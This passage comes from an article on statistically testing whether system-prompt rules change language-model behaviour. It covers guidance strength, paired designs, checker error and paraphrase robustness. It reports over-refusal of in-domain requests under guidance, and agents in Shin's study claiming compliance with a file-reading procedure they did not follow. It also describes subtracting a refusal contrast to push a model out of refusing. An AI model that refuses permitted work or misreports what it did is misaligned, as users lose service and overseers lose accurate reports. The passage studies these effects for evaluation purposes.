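| Strong, but obedience starts out very rare | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| Already obeyed | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

The test works as intended for the weak rule and the one with no effect. But someone who stopped at γ = 2 would probably call the strong rule's curve flat, even though that rule makes obedience ten times as likely. That curve is nearly flat because obedience has little room left to increase.

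A rising curve can also mislead. Any consistent shift towards obedience, even a tiny one, produces high compliance at a large enough γ. A rule that raised obedience from 5% to 5.1% would need a γ of about 140 to reach 50%, so the γ at which compliance rises matters as much as the rise itself. An irrelevant rule of the same length might produce a similar curve. Garbled text can also pass some checks, since a nonsensical reply probably states no price.

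In this simple case, the values at γ = 0 and γ = 1 determine all the others, so amplification adds no information. Anyone who can apply guidance also has the token probabilities and can calculate log-ratios directly. Sweeping γ is still useful for whole replies, where many small shifts combine in ways that are hard to predict and a checker has to judge the result.

In *PromptCD*, Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) recorded shifts that were too weak to change the answer. They asked Llama-2-7B-Chat factual questions, then added a false statement and an instruction to answer from it. One statement was that the official language of France is English. The table covers three cases in which the model still gave the answer it had learned in training. The "lead" is the logit of the learned answer minus that of the answer in the statement. The last column gives the γ at which the two answers would tie, calculated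 with the odds formula and assuming that both measurements were taken at the same point in the same reply.

| Remembered answer | Answer in the statement | Lead before | Lead after | γ needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | English | 7.06 | 0.52 | 1.08 |
| Europe | Australia | 13.66 | 4.64 | 1.51 |
| Spanish | Arabic | 2.00 | 1.29 | 2.83 |

"Arabic" started closest to winning but needs the most amplification, because the added text moved it least. The shifts combine the effects of the false statement and the instruction, so they do not show the effect of the instruction alone.

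### When compliance rises for the wrong reason

Dong and colleagues tested guidance on system prompts with five open-weight models and five benchmarks, at α = 0, 1 and 2 (γ = 1, 2 and 3). For IFEval, they used GPT-4o to move each constraint into the system prompt and leave the task in the user's message. OffTopicEval gives the model a narrow role, such as medical assistant, and measures how often it accepts requests within its domain and refuses others. They sampled 50 requests of each kind for each of 21 domains. The other three benchmarks covered opinions that match a persona, pretended maths ability, and writing at the level of a given age.

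Each cell below gives the percentages at γ = 1, 2 and 3.

| Model | Strict accuracy on IFEval | In-domain requests accepted | Off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8, 65.0, 60.3 | 53.3, 36.5, 25.1 | 65.5, 76.2, 86.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9, 68.0, 61.0 | 88.8, 83.8, 75.0 | 33.1, 46.5, 59.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3, 70.4, 65.6 | 90.4, 79.9, 73.1 | 51.9, 61.3, 78.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8, 80.3, 76.7 | 98.9, 72.5, 43.9 | 17.9, 60.6, 80.7 |
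| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9, 81.5, 73.9 | 80.3, 66.0, 61.0 | 50.3, 75.5, 77.2 |

On IFEval, Llama-3.1-8B gained 8.5 points at γ = 2. The other models gained between 1.1 and 2.5 points, then fell below their starting scores at γ = 3. Dong and colleagues give the average gain as 5.2 points, but the figures in their table average 3.1. The table has no confidence intervals, so the smaller gains could be noise.

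The models did well at refusing off-topic requests, but as α rose, they also refused more of the requests that they should have accepted. Dong and colleagues write that in-domain acceptance "remains stable or even increases", but their table shows it falling for every model. They acknowledge the fall later in the paper and attribute it to over-refusal. At γ = 3, Llama-3.1-8B refused more than half of the requests that it was supposed to answer.

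The benchmark's overall score hides much of this drop in acceptance. The score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average refusal rate on plain and disguised off-topic requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 17.6 to 49.9 at γ = 2 and was still 49.0 at γ = 3, although acceptance fell by 29 points between those two settings.

The gap between a model's refusal rate on off-topic requests and its lower rate on in-domain ones shows whether it became more selective or merely refused more. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 17 points at γ = 1, 33 at γ = 2 and 25 at γ = 3. Doubling the log-ratio made the model more selective, but raising γ to 3 mostly made it refuse more requests of both kinds. Qwen-2.5-7B's gap shrank from 19 points to 11, whereas the two larger Qwen models had their widest gaps at γ = 3.

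A general push towards refusal also appears in a study of over-refusal, where models decline harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used the title of their paper, *Please refuse to answer me!*, as a system prompt and compared results with and without it to find which tokens lead to refusals. They then either added this difference for every request or subtracted it for every request. The figures are averages over three models.

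| Method | Harmless requests refused | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 29.5% | 99.5% |
| Contrast always added | 48.0% | 99.9% |
| Contrast always subtracted | 14.8% | 97.5% |
| Contrast added or subtracted as needed | 19.2% | 99.6% |

With a fixed contrast, both refusal rates moved in the same direction, though the rate for malicious requests had little room to rise. The adaptive method in the last row adds the contrast only if the model's most probable token is the same with and without the refusal prompt, and the model is nearly as confident in that token without the prompt as with it. Otherwise, the method subtracts the contrast. The method therefore separates harmful from harmless requests by how the model responds without the refusal prompt, and uses the contrast only to push the model towards or away from refusing.

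A more closely matched comparison prompt can reduce the side effects. In a second OffTopicEval experiment, Dong and colleagues replaced the default comparison prompt with one describing an overly helpful assistant that answers everything regardless of its role. At γ = 4, Llama-3.1-8B refused 62.8% of off-topic requests and still accepted 96.2% of in-domain ones. With the default prompt as the comparison, it had accepted only 72.5% of in-domain requests at a similar refusal rate of 60.6%. The improvement may be because the overly helpful prompt targets the behaviour in question, whereas the default prompt differs from the role prompt in many ways.

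At γ = 4, four of the five models refused fewer off-topic requests disguised to trick them than they did without guidance. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of these requests rose, but only from 1.4% to 4.8%. These results are evidence against Dong and colleagues' claim that the benefit is also especially clear on disguised requests.

### When the curve stays flat

Mu and colleagues raised the guidance strength γ from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and calculated 95% confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the test cases. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a version they trained further to obey system prompts, partly on pairs of better and worse replies.

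The RealGuardrails benchmark uses system prompts based on those of real assistants. Its 504 distractor cases give the model examples of unrelated tasks, and its 239 handwritten cases include direct conflicts between the user and the system prompt. TensorTrust comes from a game in which players try to steal or bypass an access code. S-RuLES sets rules for games and security tasks, and the user tries to get the model to break them.

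| Test | Original model, γ = 1 | Original model, γ = 2 | Further trained, γ = 1 | Further trained, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealGuardrails, distractors | 63.3% | 76.8% | 81.3% | 83.9% |
| RealGuardrails, handwritten | 51.9% | 55.6% | 66.5% | 66.1% |
| IFEval constraints in the system prompt | 66.6% | 75.1% | 84.0% | 83.4% |
| TensorTrust | 55.4% | 61.0% | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| S-RuLES | 62.3% | 60.7% or 63.3% | 85.3% | 84.4% or 86.1% |

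S-RuLES has two figures at γ = 2 because Mu and colleagues tried two comparison prompts, one with no system prompt and one with only the numbered rules removed.

The original model's improvement on distractors is convincing because the intervals do not overlap (58.9% to 67.5% at γ = 1 and 73.0% to 80.4% at γ = 2). On the handwritten cases, the intervals overlap so much that the gain could be chance. Improvement can also come with only a small increase in γ, as on the IFEval constraints, where the original model had already reached 75.3% at γ = 1.2.

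On S-RuLES, both models have flat curves, but their compliance rates differ by 23 points. A flat curve therefore doesn't show whether a model usually follows a rule or often breaks it. Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance may amplify mechanisms the model already has for giving the system prompt priority. If so, further training may have strengthened the same mechanisms and left guidance with less to add, but they did not test this.

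The plausibility threshold can also flatten a curve. Mu and colleagues excluded any token less than a tenth as probable as the top one. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a user asks how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. Qwen3-8B's most probable first token is "I", at 60.8%, which starts a refusal. "Kill" has a probability of 0.87% and "Sure" 0.41%. Subtracting the refusal contrast raised "Kill" to 90.3%. A threshold of a tenth on the original distribution would have excluded every token below 6.1%, including "Kill" and "Sure", at any guidance strength. Before concluding that a contrast contains no useful signal, an evaluator should repeat the test with a lower threshold and check that the text remains coherent.

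The rule's wording is another possible cause. Dong and colleagues worded the IFEval system prompts for Qwen-2.5-7B in five ways with the same meaning. Raising γ from 1 to 2 increased strict accuracy by 1.2 points for one wording and by 11.6 for another. Someone who tested only the wording with the 1.2-point gain might have concluded that guidance had almost nothing to amplify.

### Where gains turn into damage

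Sanchez and colleagues ran an early test of guidance with human judges in 2023. They edited the default system prompt of GPT4All-J, a small chatbot, to ask for replies in a particular style, such as sad. They drew 1,740 random combinations of 25 system prompts and 46 user prompts. For each, they generated one ordinary reply and one guided reply, with the guided reply using a whole-number γ from 1 to 6 and the default system prompt as the comparison.

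Seventy-one people cast 611 votes without knowing which reply was guided. At γ = 3, they preferred the guided reply 75% of the time for following the system prompt and 52% of the time for relevance to the user's request. Guidance at that strength therefore did not seem to make replies less relevant, but relevance declined from γ = 4 onwards.

If the votes were spread evenly, each strength received only about 100, which gives the 75% a margin of error of eight or nine points. A preference also shows only which reply was better, so voters could favour the guided one even when neither was sad.

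In the same paper's tests on grade-school maths problems, the share of replies with a properly formatted answer stayed high at large values of γ, but accuracy fell. A check of format alone would have missed the drop. In a programming test, a 350-million-parameter model's first attempt passed 11.0% of the time at γ = 1, 11.8% at γ = 1.1 and 8.6% at γ = 2.

Guidance can go wrong in these ways because the contrast includes every change that the prompt causes, whether or not it helps the model obey. Kim, Kang and Kim (2026) make this point in *SyRuP* and add a second signal, a score for each candidate token. The score comes from a small component they trained on about 65,000 examples, each with a better and a worse reply to the same system prompt. A model judge then rated, from 1 to 5, how well replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B met the system prompt.

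| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 3.25 |
| Trained score alone | 3.43 |
| Contrast alone | 3.68 |
| Both | 3.95 |

The contrast raised the judge's rating more than the trained score did, but combining the two raised it further, so the contrast evidently misses something that affects the rating. That may not be obedience to the system prompt, because the training examples came from the same family of data as the test, and the trained score may reflect what the judge rates highly in general. The rating was highest when the contrast had a weight equivalent to γ = 3, and fell slightly at γ = 4.

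The best strength varies with the model, the task and the comparison prompt. Dong and colleagues found that rules that conflict with a model's usual behaviour as a helpful assistant tend to need more amplification than rules about format. They recommend starting between γ = 1.5 and γ = 2.

### Strengthening a rule does not show that it worked before

Dong and colleagues also asked models to solve maths problems while playing either a weak or a strong maths student. For the weak student, a lower score means the model followed the instruction better.

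| Model | Student | Accuracy at γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Weak | 91.0% | 31.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Strong | 92.5% | 90.0% | 75.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Weak | 19.0% | 13.0% | 10.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Strong | 89.0% | 88.0% | 81.5% |

With ordinary decoding, Qwen-2.5-14B solved almost as many problems playing the weak student as playing the strong one. At γ = 2, its accuracy fell by about 60 points as the weak student but by only 2.5 as the strong student. General damage would have lowered both, so the weak-student prompt must have shifted the probabilities in a useful direction. At γ = 3, the strong student's accuracy also fell well below its starting point, and damage may explain part of the drop to 11.0%. The scores also don't show whether the wrong answers resembled a weak student's mistakes.

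At γ = 3, Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen-2.5-14B both scored about 11% as the weak student, although the ordinary prompt had already worked well on Olmo and had done almost nothing on Qwen. A reader who saw only the amplified scores would miss this difference.

Bi and colleagues report large gains on a safety benchmark. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attacks that produced a safe reply rose from 17.6% to 76.0%. But the 17.6% comes from the original model without their safety prompt, and they don't report a result for the prompt without amplification, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the prompt. Their tests of whether models answer from a supplied passage do include prompt-only methods. On one set of questions, the best of these prompts produced almost all of the improvement without guidance. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave the passage's answer 43.4% of the time by default, 74.6% with that prompt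 and 76.0% with the full method.

The sweeps by Dong and Mu have the opposite gap. Dong and Mu start at γ = 1, with the system prompt already in place, and report no compliance rate for the comparison prompt alone. Llama-3.1-8B's 8.5-point gain on IFEval therefore shows the effect of doubling the log-ratio, but not the effect of adding the constraints.

A developer who plans to use guidance in a product should compare the guided model with the comparison prompt, because customers will receive guided replies. Most developers will use the rule without guidance, so the relevant figure for them is the rule effect, the change in compliance between γ = 0 and γ = 1.

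## Testing the effect on sampled outputs

When a model returns only text, the evaluator has to estimate the rule's effect by counting compliant replies under each prompt. These counts vary between runs of the same test. A good design reduces that variation and accurately estimates what remains.

### Running both prompts on the same requests

The procedure for the price rule would be as follows.

1. Collect requests to which the rule applies, such as questions about what a plan costs, and requests to which it does not, such as questions about passwords.
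2. Choose the comparison prompt, and fix the model version, temperature and available tools.
3. Run every request with each prompt, starting a new conversation each time. Alternate between the prompts, so that if the provider updates the model halfway through, the update affects both about equally.
4. Repeat the runs if the budget allows.
5. Strip out the system prompts, shuffle the replies, and have the checker answer the same question about each one, such as "Does this reply state a price?"
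6. Compare the two replies to each request as a pair.

Testing requests outside the rule's scope shows whether the rule changes behaviour it should leave alone. For example, if a rule tells an assistant to send price questions to the sales team, a test of only price questions would miss that the assistant has also started sending people with forgotten passwords there.

Hiding the condition matters because a checker that can tell which replies came from the prompt with the rule may score them more leniently when it is unsure. Shuffling alone doesn't always hide the condition, because some replies mention the rule, for example by beginning "I've been asked not to discuss prices".

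### A worked example with 200 requests

Suppose the evaluator runs 200 requests once with each prompt and gets these invented results.

| | Complies without the rule | Violates without the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with the rule | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| Violates with the rule | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Compliance is 80% with the rule and 70% without it, so the rule effect is 10 percentage points. In 160 of the 200 pairs, both replies comply or both violate, so these pairs add nothing to this difference. In the other 40 pairs, only the reply with the rule complies in 30 and only the reply without it complies in 10, so the effect is (30 − 10) / 200, or 10 percentage points.

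McNemar's test uses only the disagreeing pairs. If the rule had no effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Forty tosses split 30 to 10 or more unevenly about twice in a thousand attempts, so p is about 0.002. For larger samples, the usual approximation is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-10)^2}{40} = 10$$

where $b$ and $c$ are the two kinds of disagreeing pair. This also gives a p-value of about 0.002.

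The p-value does not show how large the effect is, so the evaluator should report a 95% interval too. With $n$ pairs, it is approximately

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n} = 0.10 \pm 0.06$$

or about 4 to 16 points. If the evaluator had ignored the pairing and treated the replies as two separate groups of 200, the interval would run from about 2 to 18 points, and p would be 0.02. Pairing helps because some requests are much harder to comply with than others, and comparing replies to the same request removes that difference. Matching the precision of the paired test without pairing would take nearly twice as many requests.

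The rule may not have caused all ten violations in the pairs that comply only without it, because replies to the same prompt also vary. If a model complies with a request 80% of the time, two replies to the same prompt will differ in compliance in 32% of pairs. Running the comparison prompt twice on each request shows how much disagreement to expect from sampling alone.

### How many requests are enough

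The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the effect, $\delta$, and on the share of pairs that disagree, $d$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

pairs. A 5-point effect with 20% of pairs disagreeing takes about 625. The table gives other cases, rounded to the nearest five.

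| Effect | 10% of pairs disagree | 20% disagree | 40% disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 75 | 155 | 310 |
| 5 points | 310 | 625 | 1,255 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 | 7,845 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs. A test with 50 requests can therefore detect only large effects, so a result of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that a rule does nothing.

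It is tempting to reach 1,000 pairs by running 200 requests five times each, but repeated runs of one request tend to give similar results. If the correlation between the differences from repeated pairs is $\rho$ and each request has $m$ pairs, the variance is larger than for independent pairs by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With five pairs per request and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 1,000 pairs carry about as much information as 333 independent ones. If the pairs vary as much as those in the worked example, the margin of error is 4.7 points. A calculation that ignored the repetition would give 2.7. Even unlimited repeats would only reduce the margin to 4.3 points, because 200 requests are still a small sample of what customers might ask. Using 1,000 different requests, with one pair each, would reduce it to 2.7.

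The simplest correct analysis is to average the differences for each request, then calculate the interval from the 200 averages. Requests can also resemble one another. Ten questions written from one template are closer to one independent request than to ten, so the analysis should average or resample them as a group.

Testing many rules makes a false positive more likely. If an evaluator tests 20 rules that do nothing, using independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0025, so the worked example would still pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/20, the next with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. The largest p-value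 that falls below its own threshold passes, along with all smaller ones. If the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.002, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05, two rules pass under Bonferroni and four pass under Benjamini–Hochberg.

A larger sample does not help if the model already complies nearly all the time under the comparison prompt. If 97% of those replies comply, the rule can raise compliance by at most 3 percentage points. The evaluator needs harder requests, such as those from customers who insist on a price, and should report the baseline compliance rate next to the effect.

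Using the model's own replies to choose those requests can bias the comparison. Suppose a model complies 70% of the time on every request, and the evaluator runs the comparison prompt once and keeps only the requests where the model violated the rule. Baseline compliance on those requests is then 0%, because only violations were kept. If the evaluator then adds a useless rule and runs the model again, compliance will return to about 70%, and the rule will appear to have raised it by 70 points. The evaluator can avoid this by discarding the replies used for selection and running both prompts again on the chosen requests.

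### When the checker makes mistakes

Two numbers describe a checker's accuracy. Its sensitivity is the share of compliant replies that it passes, and its specificity is the share of violating replies that it fails. If both are the same for the two prompts, the measured effect is

$$\text{measured effect} = \text{true effect} \times (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)$$

With 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity, the factor is 0.8, so a true effect of 12.5 points appears as 10 points. The 80% and 70% in the worked example would correspond to true compliance rates of 81.25% and 68.75%. Dividing the interval by 0.8 gives about 5 to 20 points.

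That correction assumes that the evaluator knows the error rates exactly. An 85% specificity estimated from 100 hand-labelled violating replies has a margin of error of 7 points, which alone could put the true effect anywhere from about 11.5 to 13.7 points. Checker errors also make the effect harder to detect. Shrinking the measured effect to 0.8 of its true size increases the required number of pairs by more than half, before counting the extra disagreement that the errors create.

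Errors that differ between the prompts are worse, because they can make the rule appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose true compliance is 70% under both prompts, and the checker passes 95% of compliant replies. It also passes 15% of violating replies written without the rule, but 30% of those written with it, perhaps because the rule makes them sound more guarded. Measured compliance is then 71.0% without the rule and 75.5% with it. Hiding from the checker which prompt was used does not prevent this error, because the misleading tone is part of the reply. The evaluator has to check samples from each prompt by hand and estimate the error rates separately.

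The scoring instructions must also define what counts as the answer. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) asked a Gemini model to classify a borrower's risk and explain its classification. In some replies, the model first answered "High risk" and later corrected this to "Medium risk", the right answer. Scoring only the opening words counts these replies as errors, while scoring the whole reply gives the model 100% accuracy on that prompt.

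### Comparing whole answer distributions

Without a compliance checker, an evaluator can still test whether a rule changes a model's answers in any direction. Garcia-Lorite and Merino run one request many times in separate sessions, group replies that mean the same thing, and calculate the share of runs that give each answer. They then compare the shares under two prompts using total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence.

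In one experiment, a language model was asked to name the best music album ever, with only one album allowed in the reply. Each prompt was run 50 times. The table shows results at a temperature of 0.8 for three sentences added before the question.

| Added sentence | Share answering *The Dark Side of the Moon* | Total variation from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0 |
| The album is overrated | 74% | 0.16 |
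| I don't like Pink Floyd | 18% | 0.72 |
| I don't like *The Dark Side of the Moon* | 0% | 0.90 |

The 18% follows from the total variation, because this album was the only answer that became less common. These replies recommended a Pink Floyd album to someone who had just said they disliked the band. The true rate behind the 0% may be above zero. If it were 6%, the album would still be absent from all 50 runs about one time in twenty, and at higher temperatures it did appear in 4% of replies.

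Distances calculated from samples are too large on average. Two batches of 50 replies from the same prompt will rarely contain each answer in identical proportions, and every difference adds to the distance. If a question has 20 equally common answers, the total variation distance between two such batches is about a third on average. To estimate how much of a distance is noise, the evaluator can randomly shuffle the condition labels within each request, recalculate the distance, and repeat this a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffled distances that are at least as large as the original.

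With many requests, the evaluator should calculate a distance for each and then average them. If a rule changes "yes" to "no" on half of the requests and "no" to "yes" on the other half, the pooled shares stay the same, so the pooled distance is zero. The method works best for short answers because grouping long replies by meaning requires judgement, and grouping errors can distort the distance just as a checker's errors distort the rule effect.

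Garcia-Lorite and Merino test whether a change is an improvement by naming the undesirable answers in advance and measuring how much the combined share of those answers falls. This drop is the rule effect for a rule that bans them.

### Changes the rule did not ask for

To catch side effects, an evaluator can score the same pairs of replies on accuracy, completeness or compliance with other rules.

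In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that assign a role, such as "as a data scientist". They took real conversations in which users had assigned a role and wrote two otherwise identical versions of each request, one with the role and one without. Both versions included explicit constraints that a program could check, such as a fixed number of sentences. A language model scored the other qualities. The table shows how much adding the role changed each score, in percentage points of its scale.

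| Model | Followed the explicit constraints | Expert depth | Completeness of procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | −24.5 | +19.8 | +13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −27.0 | +18.5 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | −27.1 | +19.6 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | −28.9 | +19.3 | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +7.7 | +10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −0.2 | −4.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +10.5 | +3.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −30.1 | +1.0 | +3.8 |

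Every model became much worse at following the constraints. Compliance fell most for constraints on the reply's content and changed less for those on its outer format. A developer who added a role and measured only expertise would miss this decline. The gains were less consistent. The paper's abstract reports better depth and procedure across eight models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on neither.

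The constraint results are the most reliable because they do not depend on a judge. The largest Qwen model, which was also one of the models under test, judged the other results. Ji and colleagues had Gemini, GPT and Claude models rescore 200 of the pairs. The gains in depth and procedure remained, but the changes in factual correctness and in consistency between turns reversed under some judges. Three people also scored 100 pairs without knowing the condition, and agreed with the Qwen judge about as well as with one another.

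Adding a role also slightly increased unsupported details, such as invented statistics, in most models. The increase disappeared after adjusting for reply length, which suggests that the role adds these details by making replies longer. The increase should still be listed as a side effect, because users receive the extra invented details either way.

Even a rule that asks for what the model already does can have side effects. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, collected problems that a model had solved correctly and described five features of each solution, such as its length, its method or a word it contained. They added these descriptions to the problem as constraints and ran the model again. Although the original solutions already satisfied the constraints, the models did not solve all the problems again.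 Across 21 models, the share solved again ranged from 64.1% to 91.4%, averaged over mathematics, question answering and programming. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest share. GPT-4.1 mini again solved 94.3% of its mathematics problems but only 50.8% of its programming problems.

These figures need a control. The study selected problems that the model had just solved, so the baseline is 100% and any change to the prompt can only lower it. Qi and colleagues tested for this effect in mathematics by rewriting the problems to be longer without adding constraints.

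| Model | Solved again after a longer rewording | Solved again with constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6% | 87.2% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7% | 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2% | 90.3% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5% | 91.3% |

The loss from rewording alone, which the study calls negligible, averages 5.4 points, about half of the 10.6-point loss with constraints. The constraints therefore seem to lower these models' mathematics scores by about 5 points. The study has no rewording control for programming, where the losses were much larger.

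The design also leaves out problems that the model failed without the constraints but might have solved with them. It therefore counts only one of the two kinds of disagreeing pair in the worked example, so it shows that constraints break some correct solutions but not how much they lower accuracy overall. Some of the broken solutions were also correct in substance and failed on details such as a missing unit.

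Both studies measured qualities that researchers chose in advance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for differences that nobody thought to measure. The method gives two versions of a model the same prompts, grouped by topic. For each topic, a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and writes a sentence describing how the versions differ. A second language model then reads replies to other prompts on that topic, without knowing which version wrote them, and scores how well each reply fits the description. The method keeps the description if the scores separate the two versions by more than chance would explain, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

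To test the search, Pope and colleagues gave a Gemini model a prompt with one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the persona. They ran the search four times for each persona, on 35 topics unrelated to it. On average, 34.6 of the 35 descriptions survived. Using the scores to choose between one reply from each version would be right 94% of the time on the original topic and 88% on others. In every run, at least one description matched the hidden persona, and on average 65% did.

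The other descriptions that passed the statistical test mostly described related but vaguer traits, so a description can pass without stating the main change. The search may also miss the side effects of an ordinary rule about prices or refunds, because the personas were chosen for showing up clearly in writing. The search is most useful for suggesting what to measure in a separate paired test.

### Rules about how the work is done

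Some rules govern how a model does a task rather than what it writes in its reply. An auditor might tell an agent to open each of 50 files separately, but an agent that ran one bulk command could write the same summary as one that obeyed. The tool-call log, the software's record of each action the agent took, shows whether it followed the rule.

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested rules of this kind and defines the gap as

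$$\text{Compliance Gap} = \text{share of sessions that claim compliance} - \text{share that comply according to the log}$$

In the default condition, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions and followed it in none, so the gap between its agreement and its compliance was 100 points. Five other models also had 0% compliance in that condition. The table shows the percentage of files opened individually under four versions of the prompt, with ten sessions for each model and version.

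| Model | "Check these files" (default) | "Do NOT batch read" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 48 | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 93 | 70 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 0 | 66 | 75 | 61 |

Shin presents the 0% as a universal failure to follow instructions, but the paper does not print the full prompts, and its summary of the default version contains no rule about opening files separately. If the default prompt had no such rule, 0% is the baseline, and explicitly banning batch reading raised the rate by an average of 66 points. If every version contained the rule, as Claude's promises suggest, the models did fail to follow it by default, but the experiment cannot measure the rule's effect because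 it has no run without the rule.

The deadline column is surprising on either reading, because mentioning a deadline is not an instruction to open files one at a time, yet it raised the average more than the explicit ban did. Almost any extra sentence might have had a similar effect, so an irrelevant instruction would be a useful control.

The same doubt applies to the study's comparison of tasks. Models recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of sessions that required it, but masked personal data before analysing it in only 4%. Shin argues that training rewards detailed explanations but not following steps in order. But models may often explain their decisions without being told to, in which case the 97% is weak evidence that the rule had an effect. Running each task without its instruction would show how much the instruction changed each rate.

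Compliance also depends on the available tools. In the file task, removing the tools for delegating or batching the work raised compliance from 0% to 74.7%. Much of that increase comes from removing the shortcut, so a paired test of a process rule has to offer the same tools under both prompts.

Readers who saw only the final text were very poor at detecting compliance. Nine people without specialist training judged 29 sessions, and by majority vote they recognised none of the 15 in which the model had complied. Random guessing among the three possible labels would have identified about five, so the readers leaned towards the other two labels. Language models used as judges were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, slightly better than chance.

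Shin also offers a proof that nobody can recover the gap from text alone. The proof assumes that the part of the behaviour the text does not predict on average is statistically independent of the text, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Real replies can contain clues, such as a detail that appears in only one file. A safer conclusion is that the text is unreliable evidence of the gap.

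For a process rule, the checker should therefore be a program that reads the log. The evaluator runs each task with and without the rule and compares, for example, the share of files that the agent opened separately. Since this share can take any value from 0% to 100%, McNemar's test does not apply, and the evaluator should calculate an interval for the average difference between paired runs. The log shows whether the agent opened a file, but not whether it used the contents. To test whether models used them, Shin planted errors in the files and counted how many the models found.

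## Testing whether the effect survives a paraphrase

Developers edit their prompts, so they need to know whether a rule's effect depends on its exact wording. An evaluator can find out by testing several wordings of the same rule instead of just one.

1. Write rewordings of several kinds, such as different vocabulary, a different word order, a prohibition instead of a request, and a longer version.
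2. Check that exactly the same replies satisfy every wording.
3. Run each wording on the same requests, and use one comparison prompt for all of them.
4. Report the rule effect for each wording, with the mean, the worst effect and the gap between best and worst.

Each rewording should go in the same place in an otherwise identical prompt, because compliance can also vary with the number of rules and with a rule's position in the list. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, found both effects when they gave five models lists of up to 20 rules.

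### Four wordings of one rule

Suppose a developer wants short replies, and half of the assistant's replies are under 60 words without any rule. The results below are invented.

| Wording | Compliance | Rule effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep every reply under 60 words." | 72% | 22 points |
| "Write fewer than 60 words in each reply." | 70% | 20 points |
| "Never write a reply of 60 words or more." | 68% | 18 points |
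| "The total number of words in each reply should be below 60." | 54% | 4 points |

The mean effect is 16 points, the worst is 4 and the gap is 18. A developer would report a useful rule after testing only the first wording, but would probably delete it after testing only the last.

The comparison prompt's 50% affects the mean and worst effects but not the gap, because 22 − 4 is the same as 72 − 54. If 70% of replies had been short without a rule, the gap would still be 18 points, but the mean effect would be −4 points.

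The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to understate the true effect. Testing more wordings tends to lower it further and widen the gap between the highest and lowest estimates, even if every wording works equally well. Suppose all four wordings really had an effect of 16 points, and each compliance rate had an independent standard error of 3 points, which is roughly what 200 requests give. On average, the lowest estimate would be 13 points and the gap would be 6. With ten wordings, they would be about 11 and 9.

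With four wordings and this much noise, a gap of more than 11 points would appear by chance only about one time in twenty. The 18-point gap is therefore good evidence that the last wording is weaker. However, its score of 4 points may be an underestimate, because the evaluator picked out that wording for its low score. Testing the wording again on new requests gives an estimate without this bias.

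An error in the comparison prompt's compliance rate shifts all four effects by the same amount, so averaging over wordings does not reduce it. If extra runs are possible, the comparison prompt is a good place to use them.

### Checking that the wordings are equivalent

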